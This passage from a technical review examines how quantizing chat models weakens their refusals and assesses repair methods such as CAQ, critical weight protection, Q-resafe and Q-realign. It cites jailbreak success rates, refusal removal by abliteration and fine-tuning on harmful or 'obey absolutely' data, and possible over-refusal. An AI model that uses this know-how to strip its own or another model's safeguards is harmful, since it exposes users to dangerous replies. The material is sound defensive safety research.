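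Kadadekar's builds kept a similarity above 0.97 even when they lost most of their refusals. The formula for r allows this. Suppose quantization moves every prompt's activations by the same amount towards compliance. Both means move by that amount too, so r and its cosine similarity stay the same, but every harmful prompt is now closer to getting an answer. Detecting this shift requires measuring each prompt's projection, which is how far its activations lie along the direction.

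Kaya measured the projections just before each model began to write freely. In Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start, the 4-bit build's average projection was 0.80 lower than the original's, meaning further from refusal, and the mirrored copy's was 0.13 higher. With half the error the projection was 0.36 lower than the original's, and with double the error it was 2.16 lower. These changes match the behaviour, but a Gaussian copy and the MXFP4 build lowered the projection by 0.66 and 0.61 without making the model clearly more compliant. In the free start, the 4-bit build's projection fell further, by 1.42, but compliance didn't rise.

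For Llama, projection and compliance were correlated in the expected direction across 14 copies (−0.54), but the doubled error, which reduced compliance most, moved the projection the wrong way. Rounding disturbs the refusal direction in both models, though the size of the disturbance doesn't reliably predict how a build will behave.

The length of r may help indicate which models are vulnerable. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), which appears to come from the same project as Kadadekar's audit, gives lengths of 4.7 for Llama 3.2 1B, 10.7 for the 3B model and 60.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. Phi-2 is an exception to the pattern, since it had the longest direction, at 72.3, but still lost 55 points of refusal under GPTQ. Activations also differ in scale between models, which makes the lengths hard to compare.

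### Measuring recognition before the reply

*Silent Alarm* uses a broader measure than a single direction. Its protocol, JADR, examines the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, to identify words the model may use later in its reply. For each layer, JADR takes the top 100 words and counts those on fixed lists, including one for safety (refusal, risk and illegality) and one for compliance.

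The main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces more safety words than a random harmless prompt with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 means that the model's safety words don't separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them completely. ComplAUC is the same calculation for compliance words. The two combine into a measure called safety headroom:

SH = SafetyAUC − (ComplAUC − 0.5)

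If the original model scores 0.90 on safety and 0.40 on compliance, its headroom is 1.00. A quantized build that still scores 0.90 on safety but 0.55 on compliance has a headroom of 0.85. The build identifies danger as well as the original does but is more likely to help with dangerous requests, and SafetyAUC alone would not show this change.

The protocol needs one pass through the model per prompt and no judge, so it takes much less work than generating and labelling replies. *Silent Alarm* applied it to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and checked the scores against an independent grader's assessment of the models' replies. The scores distinguished models with strong safety training from those with weak safety training, and the effects of quantization differed between bit widths.

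Both scores depend only on how prompts rank against each other, so they have the same weakness as cosine similarity. If quantization boosts the safety words equally for dangerous and harmless prompts, the ranking and SafetyAUC stay the same. These scores could therefore miss a change like the one in Kaya's 4-bit Llama build, which refused more jailbreak-style prompts whether or not they were harmful.

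## Adding a safety term to the quantization objective

Ordinary calibration compares a quantized model only with the chat model it came from, so it penalizes an error that makes the model behave more like the base model no more than any other error of the same size. Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ) adds a penalty for that kind of error. Wee and colleagues published the method in November 2025 as Alignment-Aware Quantization and renamed it in a 2026 revision. CAQ uses the OSTQuant framework, which learns rotations and channel scales before rounding, but replaces the loss used to learn them.

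CAQ needs the chat model, its base model and 128 text samples from WikiText-2. The samples are unlabelled and not specifically related to safety, so the method's only information about safety comes from differences between the two models.

### The algorithm

CAQ adjusts the transformations that OSTQuant inserts instead of fine-tuning the chat model's weights. There are several of these transformations: one rotation that runs through the whole network, separate channel scales in each block, and smaller rotations and scales inside the attention and feed-forward layers. In a model with 4,096 channels, the network-wide rotation has about 17 million entries, while the model has billions of weights.

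For each calibration sample, the method goes through these steps:

1. Run the text through the chat model and the base model, and record the probabilities that each gives to the next token.
2. Apply the current rotations and scales to the chat model, and record the resulting build's probabilities.
3. Select two sets of k tokens. The top set holds the tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The difference set holds the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat model and the base model.
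4. Within each set, divide the probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. Calculate the loss, and update the rotations and scales to reduce it.

When the loop ends, GPTQ rounds the transformed weights. The loss is

L = KL(chat ‖ build) over the top set − α · KL(base ‖ build) over the difference set

Minimizing the first term moves the quantized model towards the chat model. This term is the same loss that OSTQuant uses, so setting α to zero recovers OSTQuant. The second term is subtracted, so the loss falls as the quantized model moves away from the base model. The main experiments set α to 0.75 and k to 500, out of the roughly 128,000 tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B's vocabulary.

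A vocabulary of three tokens, with k = 2, is enough to show how the terms work:

| Next token | Chat model | Base model | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "Sure" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The top set is "Sorry" and "Sure". The difference set is "Sorry" and "The", since the two reference models agree about "Sure". Both builds divide the top set's probability in the ratio 5 to 4, while the chat model divides it 2 to 1, so the pull term is 0.026 for both builds. The pull term doesn't reflect that build A has nearly tripled the probability of "The", because "The" lies outside the top set. The push term does reflect this change. The divergence from the base model is 0.43 for build A and 1.15 for build B, which gives total losses of −0.29 and −0.84, so the method favours build B.

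If both terms covered the whole vocabulary, the loss would simplify, apart from a constant, to

−Σ (p_chat − α · p_base) · log p_build

The update raises a token's probability if the chat model gives it more than α times the base model's probability, and lowers it otherwise. In the example, the probability of "The" falls even when the build already matches the chat model, so an exact copy of the chat model doesn't always minimise the loss. The restriction to k tokens limits the update's effect, and without it a large α can ruin the build.

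Wee and colleagues argue that the loss protects safety because the tokens that matter for a safe reply should be among those that fine-tuning changed most. This would be plausible if the calibration text contained harmful requests, but it consists of Wikipedia articles, where the next token is hardly ever the start of a refusal. On such text, the models may differ more in style and formatting than in safety. CAQ can therefore protect safety only indirectly, if transformations that preserve what fine-tuning changed about continuing an encyclopedia article also preserve what it changed about answering a harmful request. This could happen, since the same weights produce both, but researchers have to test the finished builds to show it.

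### The loss acts only through rounding error

The rotations and scales are equivalent transformations, so they leave the model's output unchanged before rounding. Optimizing them with the loss can only change the rounding errors, so it can't directly teach the model a new refusal or strengthen an old one.

Suppose a channel has a weight of 0.14 and an input of 2, and another weight keeps the rounding step at 0.10. Multiplying the weight by a scale and dividing the input by the same scale gives these results, with the input left unrounded:

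| Scale | Weight | Input | Output before rounding | Rounded weight | Output after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.140 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.168 | 1.67 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.210 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

A method that minimises reconstruction error would select the scale of 1.5. If a higher output favours tokens that the chat model prefers and the base model doesn't, a strong enough push term would lead the method to select 1.2 despite the larger error. Using the direction of the error makes sense because, in Kaya's experiments, reversing the sign of a rounding error also reversed the estimated shift in behaviour.

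The loop therefore has to include rounding, but the published pseudocode doesn't show this. It computes the build's probabilities by applying the transformations to the chat model, and the quantizer appears only after the loop. If the pseudocode were followed literally, the build's probabilities would always equal the chat model's, so the loss would be the same for every rotation and scale, and no update could reduce it.

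OSTQuant-style learning compares the full-precision model with a network whose rounding is simulated. Gradients through the rounding are usually approximated with the straight-through estimator, a technique from quantization-aware training. *RoSTE* (2025) also combines this estimator with adaptive rotations, but it does so during supervised fine-tuning, so the model's weights change as well.

GPTQ does the final rounding of the weights, and the push term plays no part in how it chooses that rounding. If the loop simulates plain rounding of the weights, it tunes different errors from those in the final build. Kaya found little resemblance between GPTQ's weight errors and those of plain rounding, although in weight-only builds of other models. Some of the tuning should survive, because the transformations also determine how the activations round when the model runs. Comparing GPTQ with plain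 rounding on the same learned transformations would show how much the safety gain depends on the last step. Wee and colleagues say that CAQ should also work with other methods such as AWQ, but leave testing this to future work.

### Results with 4-bit weights and activations

All the main results are for W4A4 builds, and the safety measure is accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions. OSTQuant is the natural baseline because it is CAQ without the push term.

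| Model | Perplexity: original | OSTQuant | CAQ | SafetyBench: original | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 8.29 | 8.41 | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.94 | 7.28 | 7.56 | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.60 | 8.18 | 8.23 | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.84 | 7.07 | 7.42 | 59.8% | 57.1% | 57.8% |

On LLaMA-3.1-8B, CAQ recovers about half of the 5.1 points that OSTQuant lost, and its perplexity is 1.4% higher than OSTQuant's. On three other models, it gains 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 points. The result is least favourable on a fifth model, LLaMA-2-13B. The original, the OSTQuant build and the CAQ build all score between 55% and 56%, so there was little to recover, but CAQ raises perplexity by 9%, from OSTQuant's 6.32 to 6.90.

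The gain on LLaMA-3.1-8B is about 300 of SafetyBench's 11,435 questions, too many to be explained by the choice of questions. The 0.3-point gain on Qwen2-7B is about 34 questions and could easily be chance, since a score near 60% on a test of this length has a standard error of about half a point. This standard error doesn't include variation between builds, and each score appears to come from only one, so another random seed or calibration sample might give a different result. The largest gain is probably also somewhat overstated, because α = 0.75 and k = 500 scored highest among the settings that Wee and colleagues tried on this same model and benchmark.

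On LLaMA-3.1-8B, CAQ and OSTQuant have similar general ability, with average accuracies of 65.5% and 65.3% on 11 zero-shot tasks, so general ability doesn't explain CAQ's higher SafetyBench score. On LLaMA-2-7B, the average falls from 60.2% to 59.1%, a larger change than the 0.8 points gained in safety knowledge.

Wee and colleagues say the gains are largest in the categories that safety training targets directly, such as offensiveness and illegal activities, but their category scores don't support this very well. The table shows CAQ's score minus OSTQuant's, in percentage points.

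| SafetyBench category | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +1.2 | +7.5 | +0.5 |
| Unfairness and bias | +0.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Physical health | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Mental health | +3.2 | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| Illegal activities | +2.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Ethics and morality | +2.9 | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| Privacy and property | +8.4 | +0.1 | +1.9 |

On LLaMA-3.1-8B all seven categories improve, with privacy and property improving by far the most and offensiveness among the least. On LLaMA-2-7B the overall gain comes from offensiveness alone, since the other six changes average slightly below zero. The original chat model scored 48.2% on offensiveness, about the same as the collapsed RTN build (48.3%), while the CAQ build scored 58.6%. The original was apparently close to guessing in this category, so it had little knowledge to preserve, and the CAQ build's gain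 is hard to describe as preserving safety.

### Comparing four objectives

A fairer test of the push term keeps everything else fixed. Wee and colleagues trained the same transformations with four objectives and finished all four builds with GPTQ. The first objective minimises the mean squared error (MSE) of the outputs, the second the KL divergence from the chat model over the whole vocabulary, and the third the same divergence over the top tokens only, as in OSTQuant. The fourth is CAQ's. On LLaMA-3.1-8B the results were:

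| Objective | Perplexity | Output error (MSE) | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 8.37 | 0.4374 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| KL | 8.28 | 0.4489 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| KL over top tokens | 8.29 | 0.4568 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| CAQ | 8.41 | 0.4564 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

A different objective scores best in each column, but most of the gaps are tiny. CAQ trails the best MMLU score by 0.05 points, and the lowest and highest perplexities differ by less than 2%. CAQ has a clear lead only on SafetyBench, where it scores 2.1 points higher than the next-best objective.

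CAQ also had the highest SafetyBench score of the four objectives on LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B. If the objectives were equally good and results on different models were independent, a given objective would come first on all three with probability 1/64. This is modest evidence that the push term helps on models other than the one where its settings did best.

How much the safety term helps is less certain, because changing the objective without one can move SafetyBench scores by a similar amount. For example, restricting the KL divergence to the top tokens raised the score by 2.5 points on LLaMA-2-7B and 2.3 on Qwen2-7B, but lowered it by 0.5 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Repeating each quantization run with several seeds would show whether these differences and CAQ's smaller gains are stable.

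### Are perplexity and safety decoupled?

Wee and colleagues present their results as evidence that perplexity and safety are "decoupled" under quantization. If that were generally true, ranking builds by perplexity would say little about their ranking by safety. Their own figures allow a check with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of builds and d is the difference between a build's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

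Six standard methods have results on LLaMA-3.1-8B: RTN, GPTQ, DuQuant, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant. Their rankings on perplexity and safety are the same except that RTN and GPTQ swap places. Those two methods' ranks each differ by 1, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The swap is meaningless because both builds have collapsed. Adding the CAQ build, which ranks second on perplexity and first on safety, lowers the correlation only to 0.93.

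LLaMA-2-7B also gives a correlation of 0.94, with QuaRot and SpinQuant swapping places at perplexities of 7.67 and 7.68. Mistral-7B has the weakest correlation of the three, about 0.8, because DuQuant has the second-highest SafetyBench score but only the fourth-best perplexity. DuQuant's perplexity of 7.20 is still within 2% of OSTQuant's 7.07.

A correlation over six builds is a crude statistic, and the two collapsed builds inflate it, but it is still evidence against "decoupled" as a general description. On these models, perplexity separates broken builds from working ones and ranks the working ones in roughly the right order. It becomes unreliable when the candidates are within a few per cent of each other, which is usually the case for a developer choosing among good W4A4 methods. This limitation matters in practice, but it is narrower than a general decoupling.

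Part of the agreement may come from the benchmark, since general damage to a model lowers its SafetyBench score along with its other scores. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average score on the 11 zero-shot tasks ranks the six standard builds in the same order as perplexity. Kadadekar's and Kaya's audits suggest that refusals might follow perplexity less closely, and they are better evidence for a separation between fluency and safety than the SafetyBench table is.

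WikiText-2 supplies both the calibration samples and the perplexity test, so methods that learn from Wikipedia text may score better on it than they would on conversations or code. CAQ, however, is likely to score worse on Wikipedia because it pushes the quantized model away from its base model, and the base models predict Wikipedia better than the chat models do. CAQ's perplexity is indeed higher than OSTQuant's on all five models. A test on another collection of text would show how much of this difference extends beyond Wikipedia.

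### Refusals and over-refusal

Wee and colleagues report jailbreak results only for Qwen2-7B, the model with the smallest gain on SafetyBench. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model behind their headline result, they report only safety knowledge. A gain in knowledge does not necessarily lead to more refusals, just as Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama model became less safe without losing knowledge.

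They report no test of over-refusal, which is a serious gap for a method of this kind. Base models rarely refuse anything, so pushing a build away from its base model could make it refuse more harmless requests as well as more jailbreaks. SafetyBench would not detect this, and the lower attack success rate would look like an improvement. Kaya's 4-bit Llama build changed in this way even without a safety term. Running XSTest's safe prompts and some harmless jailbreak-style prompts through the original model, the OSTQuant build and the CAQ build would show whether CAQ increases over-refusal, and would take little work.

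### Costs and limits

CAQ adds little computing time. Quantizing LLaMA-2-7B took 26 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant. The extra time is mainly spent running the base model on the calibration text. At 16 bits, the weights of the chat and base models together occupy about 28 GB at this size. The extra time and memory are needed only during quantization. The finished build doesn't use the base model, and it should run at the same speed as OSTQuant's because the learned transformations are the same kind.

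CAQ's need for a base model may be a greater obstacle than the time it takes. It can't work on a chat model whose developer hasn't released the base version, and a related base model might not be a good substitute, because the difference set would include differences unrelated to fine-tuning. Wee and colleagues suggest, as future work, generating the contrasting examples from a single chat model instead.

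Memory limits kept their main experiments to models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and the largest model in their results has 13 billion. They also leave open how the choice of calibration text affects the outcome. This is worth testing because a few hundred conversations that include harmful and harmless requests would give the push term much more relevant differences than Wikipedia does. However, the method would then lose one of its advantages, needing no safety data.

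Weight-only quantization is the most important untested case, since people who run models at home mostly use it. CAQ might help less there, because its loss can only influence rounding error, and there is less of that when activations stay at 16 bits. At 8 bits, where audits mostly find little change in refusals, CAQ would have almost nothing to correct.

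## Protecting weights, repairing builds and restoring refusal

The contrastive loss can only change where the rounding errors fall, but other methods intervene more directly. Critical weight protection leaves the weights most important for safety unrounded, Q-resafe retrains a build after quantization, and Q-realign uses the quantization step to restore refusals that earlier fine-tuning had removed.

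### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, look for the weights on which safety and fairness depend most. They run example texts through the original model and compute the gradient of a loss with respect to every weight, which shows how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. The average squared gradient, written I, is the weight's sensitivity. Each weight then gets two scores:

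SafeScore = I_safe − β · I_gen

FairScore = I_fair − β · I_gen

For safety, I_safe comes from the harmful requests in AdvBench and I_gen from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. For fairness, I_gen comes from Wikipedia and I_fair from StereoSet, whose items offer a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending to the same context. The fairness loss is the gap between the model's losses on the two endings. The method adds the two scores, keeps the highest-ranked weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits. It requires no training and uses 128 examples from each dataset.

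Suppose one weight has a safety sensitivity of 9 and a general sensitivity of 2, and another has 10 and 12. With β = 1, their safety scores are 7 and −2, so the method ranks the first weight higher even though the second matters slightly more for safety. The method leaves weights that matter for both safety and general performance to the ordinary quantizer.

In the main experiments, 60% of the weights stay at 16 bits and the rest are stored at 4 bits. The average is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, or 9.8 GB for 7 billion weights, not counting any record of which weights stay at 16 bits. A plain 8-bit build needs only 7 GB. This is a serious drawback, since 8-bit builds usually lose little safety even without this protection. Scattered 16-bit weights are also hard for hardware to process efficiently, and Al Hakim and colleagues report no file sizes or speeds.

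### Static and dynamic quantization in several languages

Before testing their remedy, Al Hakim and colleagues measured how five ordinary quantization methods change three chat models, Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the methods are static, which means they fix the quantization steps in advance. GPTQ and AWQ store weights at 4 bits, while SmoothQuant uses 8 bits for weights and activations. The two dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), use 8 bits and compute the steps as the model runs. The dynamic methods kept the models closest to the originals, and the researchers conclude that dynamic quantization is more stable. But bit width could explain most of the difference, because SmoothQuant, the only static method at 8 bits, was about as stable as the dynamic ones on Llama and Qwen.

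SmoothQuant made Gemma produce gibberish, which the safety tests scored differently. The classifiers for two sets of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, reported attack success of 100%. The judge for a third set, MultiJail, could also label replies invalid, and it labelled 99.8% of the English replies invalid and none harmful. A broken build can therefore appear extremely dangerous if the classifier has no category for nonsense.

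Quantizing Llama with GPTQ damaged its safety knowledge but barely changed its behaviour. SafetyBench accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, close to chance, while attack success on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. By contrast, Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated model kept its knowledge but lost its refusals.

Al Hakim and colleagues used the English, Korean and Arabic versions of MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each language. GPTQ lowered Llama's share of safe replies by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. The drops in Korean and Arabic came from an increase in replies that were irrelevant or made no sense. Harmful replies became rarer, by 5.8 points in Korean and 6.1 in Arabic, so the drops don't necessarily show a loss of safety training in those languages. Qwen's GPTQ build is more concerning because its harmful replies rose by about 3 points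 in both languages.

The fairness tests cover English, French, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, and most changes were small. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model rates the more stereotypical of two sentences as more likely. Llama's score changed by no more than about 1 point in English or French in any build, which is within the sampling error for 1,676 pairs. On MBBQ, a question-answering test in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, bias scores for Llama and Qwen changed by at most 0.013 on a scale where zero means no bias, with the largest changes in Turkish.

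### What protection achieved

Al Hakim and colleagues applied their method mainly to AWQ. The first two columns give attack success, where lower is better, and the last three give the share of safe replies on MultiJail.

| Model | Version | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Original | 5.4% | 9.3% | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | AWQ | 8.0% | 8.7% | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
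| | AWQ, protected | 6.6% | 9.3% | 92.5% | 54.5% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 6.1% | 9.7% | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | AWQ | 6.0% | 9.0% | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | AWQ, protected | 4.3% | 7.3% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 3.2% | 12.7% | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | AWQ | 3.6% | 14.0% | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | AWQ, protected | 3.3% | 10.0% | 88.6% | 90.1% | 89.1% |

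Quantization did little damage in English, and the gains there are modest. On HEx-PHI's 300 requests, the improvement over plain AWQ is 12 requests for Qwen and five for Llama.

Llama's results in Korean and Arabic are too good for a method that only preserves weights. The original model gave safe replies to 15.2% of the Korean requests and harmful ones to 26.3%, and most of the rest were invalid. Even if every harmful reply had become a refusal, the safe share would have reached only about 42%. It reached 66.1%, so roughly a quarter of the requests must have gone from an invalid reply to a safe one. The same calculation for Arabic gives more than a third. There is no obvious way that keeping some weights exact and rounding the others could improve a model's Korean. A change in how the software generated replies or refusals written in English could explain the improvement, but the paper doesn't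 give the share of invalid replies for the protected builds.

It is also uncertain how much the choice of weights matters. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their score with the one from Q-resafe, again keeping 60% of Llama's weights. Attack success on Do-Not-Answer was 3.8% with Q-resafe's score and 4.3% with theirs. On HEx-PHI it was 8.3% with Q-resafe's and 7.3% with theirs, a difference of three requests. They did not run a control that keeps a random 60%. In the closest test they ran, they reversed the fairness score for Gemma to protect the weights that matter for general ability instead. Stereotypical choices on StereoSet rose from 50.5% with AWQ to 51.6%, slightly further from the neutral 50%, but a difference of about 22 items in 2,122 is weak evidence.

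The fairness gains are also hard to interpret. The examples used to score the weights and one of the tests both come from StereoSet, although from different subsets. On Jigsaw, which tests whether a model recognises toxic comments equally well across groups, protection raised Gemma's score from AWQ's 0.412 to 0.477. That is close to the original model's 0.487, but guessing would score 0.5, so the original could hardly do the task either.

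### Does quantization-aware training lose more safety?

Q-resafe starts from a build that has already lost refusals. The paper's audit compares two post-training methods, AWQ and AQLM, with two that the paper classes as quantization-aware, LLM-QAT and QLoRA. QLoRA builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the frozen one. QLoRA is a borderline case of quantization-aware training because its frozen weights are already at 4 bits.

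AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA all fine-tune on text. The audit used ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset, ten examples that train the model to obey absolutely, and ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates at 4 bits. Before fine-tuning, the rates for the 16-bit models were 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.2% for Gemma-7B-Instruct.

| Version | Llama: ordinary | Llama: obedience | Llama: harmful | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: obedience | Gemma: harmful |
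|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, fine-tuned | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% | not reported | 59.1% | 42.3% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |
| Q-resafe | 1.8% | 13.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.7% | 10.4% |

*Q-resafe* concludes that quantization-aware methods generally preserve more safety than post-training ones if the data are harmless. Al Hakim and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite view, that quantization-aware methods are more prone to losing safety. The paper's figures don't support either generalisation. With ordinary conversations, LLM-QAT did slightly better than AQLM on both models, and QLoRA did much worse than either. With the other data, AQLM sometimes did better than LLM-QAT and sometimes worse.

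The first conclusion is probably based on AWQ, whose headline figure in the audit is 42.4% on Llama. That figure comes from a harder test with varied sampling, where the original model already scored 25.1% at the same setting, so the comparable loss is about 17 points. Elsewhere the audit reports 17.4% for 4-bit AWQ, apparently on the ordinary test, which is about the same as AQLM and LLM-QAT. Of the four methods, only QLoRA stands apart, and one build of each is too few to distinguish the other three.

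The 16-bit row shows that quantization causes little of the damage from harmful data. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the unquantized Llama model from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.3%, close to AQLM's 81.9% with the same data. The paper gives no 16-bit figure after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the case that matters most to a careful developer, so some of the 16.9% to 42.3% there could also come from the fine-tuning.

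### Training a build to answer like its original

Q-resafe's repair needs prompts but no human labels. It gives each prompt to the original and to the build, marks the original's reply as preferred and the build's as dispreferred, and trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(y_w)/π₀(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π₀(y_l) ] )

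Here y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the other, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the build before repair, and σ is the logistic function. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the original's reply by 20 nats and lowers that of the build's reply by 30, the loss falls to 0.47 with the paper's β of 0.01. Because the loss depends on ratios to π₀, it also discourages large departures from the build, which should help preserve the build's other abilities.

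The method updates only the weights that seem critical for safety, by default the top 60%, and selects them again every 1,000 steps. It scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, averaged over the prompts. This can rank weights differently from the squared gradient used by Al Hakim and colleagues. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 1 scores higher than a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 under this method (0.5 versus 0.06), but lower under the squared gradient (1 versus 9).

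Q-resafe trains LoRA's two thin matrices, then quantizes their product and adds it to the build's weights, so the repaired model stays at low precision. The number of trained parameters depends on the rank, which is the inner dimension of the two matrices, and the paper gives two values for it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the pair has as many entries as the matrix itself at the main text's rank of 2,048, and a sixteenth as many at the appendix's rank of 128.

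With UltraChat prompts, the repaired builds of Llama had the lowest attack success at every bit width:

| Bit width | Q-resafe | LLM-QAT | AWQ | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.6% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 1.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 bits | 5.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 12.4% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

The repaired Llama build kept its general quality. At 4 bits, it scored 69.7 on AlpacaEval and 7.14 on MT-Bench, both tests of helpfulness, compared with 71.4 and 6.65 for the original.

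Few UltraChat prompts call for a refusal, so most of the pairs can only have taught the build to write more like the original in general. Its refusals apparently came back too. This somewhat supports the assumption behind the contrastive loss that text unrelated to safety can help preserve safety behaviour, though Q-resafe changes the weights themselves and has far more freedom.

The preference pairs seem to account for most of the reduction in attack success. On an LLM-QAT build, ordinary DPO with the same kind of data lowered attack success to 1.5%, and Q-resafe lowered it to 1.6%. On a QLoRA build, both reached 2.4%. Q-resafe's advantage was speed, at 1.2 GPU-hours against 9.6 and 3.8. Supervised fine-tuning, which has no dispreferred replies, left attack success at 12.4% and 26.9% on the two builds.

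The results with obedience and harmful data call for more caution. In the published algorithm, Q-resafe uses only the prompts from a dataset, and the original model writes the preferred replies. The other methods were trained on the harmful answers, which made their task much harder.

*Q-resafe* also reports repairs to models quantized in three formats from bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library. Attack success fell from 19.2% to 5.2% for LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% for NF4 and from 35.2% to 6.0% for FP4. The starting figure for LLM.int8() is surprising because Al Hakim and colleagues found that format close to the original on all three of their models. One possible reason is that the system prompt in *Q-resafe* tells the model always to carry out the user's instructions, which could expose a weakness that a neutral prompt wouldn't.

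For AWQ, Q-resafe skips the preference training. It keeps the critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the others, as in critical weight protection. At the sampling setting where AWQ had raised Llama's attack success rate from 25.1% to 42.4%, keeping those weights at 16 bits lowered the rate to 25.0%. If the default of treating 60% of weights as critical applies here too, the "4-bit" build is again larger than an 8-bit one.

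### Restoring refusals lost in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data look harmless. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) repair that damage during quantization. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the LLaMA-2-7B chat model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, mixed with harmful examples. When 5% of the data were harmful, the model gave harmful replies to 40.38% of AdvBench requests. Q-realign reduced this to 7.88%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 47.97% to 47.23%.

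Quantization didn't cause the damage in this experiment, and the finished build is W8A8, a mild compression that seldom changes refusals much. The result therefore shows that a model can be repaired during quantization, but not that the method prevents the losses found in 4-bit builds.

Q-realign works in three stages:

1. Record the chat model's activations before fine-tuning, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, for 500 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 500 harmful ones from a dataset called BeaverTails. At each layer, fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates v · h + b from the activations h and gives a positive score for harmful prompts.
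2. Run 150 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model.
3. Quantize the model layer by layer in the OmniQuant framework, which learns channel scales and shifts along with limits for clipping the weights. For ordinary prompts, minimise the reconstruction error. For harmful prompts, minimise a softplus penalty on the probe's score.

With ĥ for the quantized model's activations, the two losses are

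ordinary prompt: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful prompt: λ · log(1 + e^−(v · ĥ + b))

Without λ, the penalty is 1.31 when the probe scores a harmful prompt at −1, 0.69 at zero and 0.05 at 3. It keeps falling as the activations move further to the harmful side, and no reconstruction term limits how far they move. Ordinary prompts have to keep their old activations, which protects the model's performance on its task. When Tan and colleagues left out the ordinary prompts, the model's text became incoherent.

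Neither loss measures refusal, so the method relies on the fine-tuned model still refusing when its activations look harmful. The fall in harmful replies suggests that it does. Tan and colleagues also decoded text directly from the middle layers and found more refusals there after the repair. That evidence is weaker because they counted refusals with a keyword list that includes "legally" and "creativity".

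This change in behaviour may seem large for 8-bit quantization. The scales and shifts cancel out before rounding, and on an 8-bit grid that reaches 2.10, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.008. But clipping at 1.90 would move the largest weight by 0.20, so clipping presumably accounts for much of the repair, although the paper doesn't test the components separately.

The method also worked on other models and with more harmful data:

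| Fine-tuned model | Harmful data | Harmful replies before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | none | 3.07% | 0.77% | 48.38% | 47.61% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5% | 40.38% | 7.88% | 47.97% | 47.23% |
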